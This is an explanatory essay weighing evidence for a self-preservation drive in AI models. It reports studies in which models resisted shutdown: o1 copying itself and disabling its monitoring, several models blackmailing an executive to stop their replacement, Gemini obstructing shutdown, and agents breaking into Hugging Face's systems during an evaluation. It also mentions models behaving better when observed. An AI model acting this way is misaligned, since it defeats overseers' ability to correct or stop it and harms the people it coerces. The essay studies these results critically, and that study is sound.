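In 2024, Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, published tests in which models found evidence that their developers wanted something different from the goal in their instructions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) quotes part of that goal: "Nothing else matters. Make sure you achieve YOUR goal at all costs". According to Chin, OpenAI's o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2% of tests. It tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5% of tests with the strong wording and less than 1% without it.

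In the case Hinton cited when he said that these systems want to survive, a chatbot copied itself after experimenters told it that nothing mattered except its goal. That instruction gave the model, o1, an obvious reason to prevent its replacement. The result shows that o1 could sometimes work out that it needed to stay in operation, but it is much weaker evidence that o1 would try to stay in operation in ordinary use.

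In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company, where they had access to its emails. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Instructing the models not to blackmail anyone reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it, so ambiguous instructions can't be the whole explanation.

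Anthropic's researchers also tested models that were given no goal and were told that their replacement would share their aims. Most still resorted to blackmail. This is the best evidence that resistance does not always depend on an assigned task. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, but others doubted that the replacement shared their aims or assumed that their shutdown would hurt the company. A model that thinks the company needs it may be resisting shutdown as a means of helping the company, even if nobody gave it that goal. The researchers suspected a combination of causes.

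Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that the scenario itself encouraged blackmail by putting strong pressure on the model and ruling out other ways to reach its goal. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly but is unlikely to be violent offstage.

They also think such studies need more mundane control conditions. For example, researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert while telling it that another is better. If the model wavered as much between desserts as between finishing a task and shutting down, that wouldn't be evidence of a special concern about shutdown. This is a good test of whether conflicting instructions are enough to explain the behaviour, but it wouldn't show what a model does when it can blackmail someone.

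The comparison to an actor is limited because actors know they are performing. Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning than when it treated it as a test, so it wasn't simply playing along with a scenario it recognised as fiction. A survival drive could explain this difference, but so could a habit of behaving better when observed.

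Anthropic reported in May 2026 that further training on examples of safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AI had reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. More recent Claude models are at or near zero on the original test. Because the training combined stories with principles, it's unclear how much the stories contributed. If they did make blackmail less likely, stories about badly behaved AI may have helped to cause it.

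Chin warns that the underlying motive could reappear in other forms, and cites later tests in which models tampered with code or helped a user commit fraud. These serious failures show that removing one kind of bad behaviour doesn't remove the others. Helping with fraud doesn't keep a model running, so the tests don't establish that a hidden survival motive produced all of these failures.

Wording also had a large effect in Migliarini and colleagues' test, in which each model judged the same software replacement from both sides. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B favoured itself at a rate of 76.6%. This fell to 67.9% when the researchers described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one, and to 32.1% when they told the model to accept replacement. Telling the reasoning version to accept replacement lowered its rate from 33.2% to 3.2%.

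When the proposed replacements were real models identified by name, the models' choices looked a little like an animal's preference for its relatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, despite Claude's stronger benchmark results. Migliarini and colleagues can't tell whether this preference came from what models learned about product families or from deliberate tuning. Neither explanation would require anything like Hamilton's rule, in which animals help relatives because doing so spreads their shared genes.

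### Seeking resources without a threat

A model can also seek resources when nobody is trying to stop it. In another of Masumori and Ikegami's experiments, food was plentiful in two parts of the grid. GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly settled down once they had enough energy and the population had reached its limit, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Exploration isn't the same as hoarding, but the difference suggests that training on human text doesn't make every model equally inclined to seek more resources.

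In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened during an evaluation of the agents' cyber abilities, not in a designed dilemma.

The incident is strong evidence that agents can seek access and information that nobody has given them. They may have done so because knowing how the evaluation scored them would have helped them do well. That would be similar to a model learning to use the second computer because it makes success more likely. But the agents' task was already about hacking, so we can't tell from this incident how often agents doing other kinds of work would go this far.

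Breaking into a company is also poor evidence of a survival drive or a wish for dominance, because the agents could have an instrumental reason to do it without fearing shutdown or caring about their rank. To show a standing drive to acquire resources, researchers would need to find agents that kept seeking access after it had stopped helping with any task.

### Which explanations survive

Ambiguous instructions probably explain much of the resistance in the maths experiments, but they don't explain why some models ignored a confirmed stop request or an explicit ban on blackmail. Means-end reasoning fits those cases better when the model had a task to protect. It also explains why the models in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's control experiment shut down without resistance once they had submitted their answers. Role-play and imitation are more plausible explanations in the case where the model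 had no assigned goal.

Imitation is difficult to test with prompts alone because almost any response has a precedent in human writing. The clearest evidence comes from studies that change the training text, such as Anthropic's work and the fine-tuning experiment in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. Together, these suggest that training text can make self-preserving behaviour more or less common.

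All of these results could occur without a standing drive for self-preservation. The blackmail by models that had been given no goal is the strongest hint of such a drive, but the scenario also gave them a dramatic role to play. Models that usually obey could still have a weak drive that clear instructions might override. The control with no unfinished task is therefore better evidence against a drive than obedience is, although it covered only three models in one artificial environment.

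*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. The review also notes that studies with striking results attract more attention, so it probably included too many of them.

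Animals' behaviour depends on circumstances, as models' does. A male redback spider sacrifices himself to an adult female but not to an immature one, because what he can gain by dying is different. But models often change their behaviour when the threat to them stays the same and only the wording changes, such as when someone adds a sentence about a game.

An animal's survival drive also continues between tasks. A rat that has just finished eating will still run from a cat. Gemini 2.5 Pro often delayed or obstructed its shutdown while it had maths problems to finish, but shut down every time after submitting its answers.
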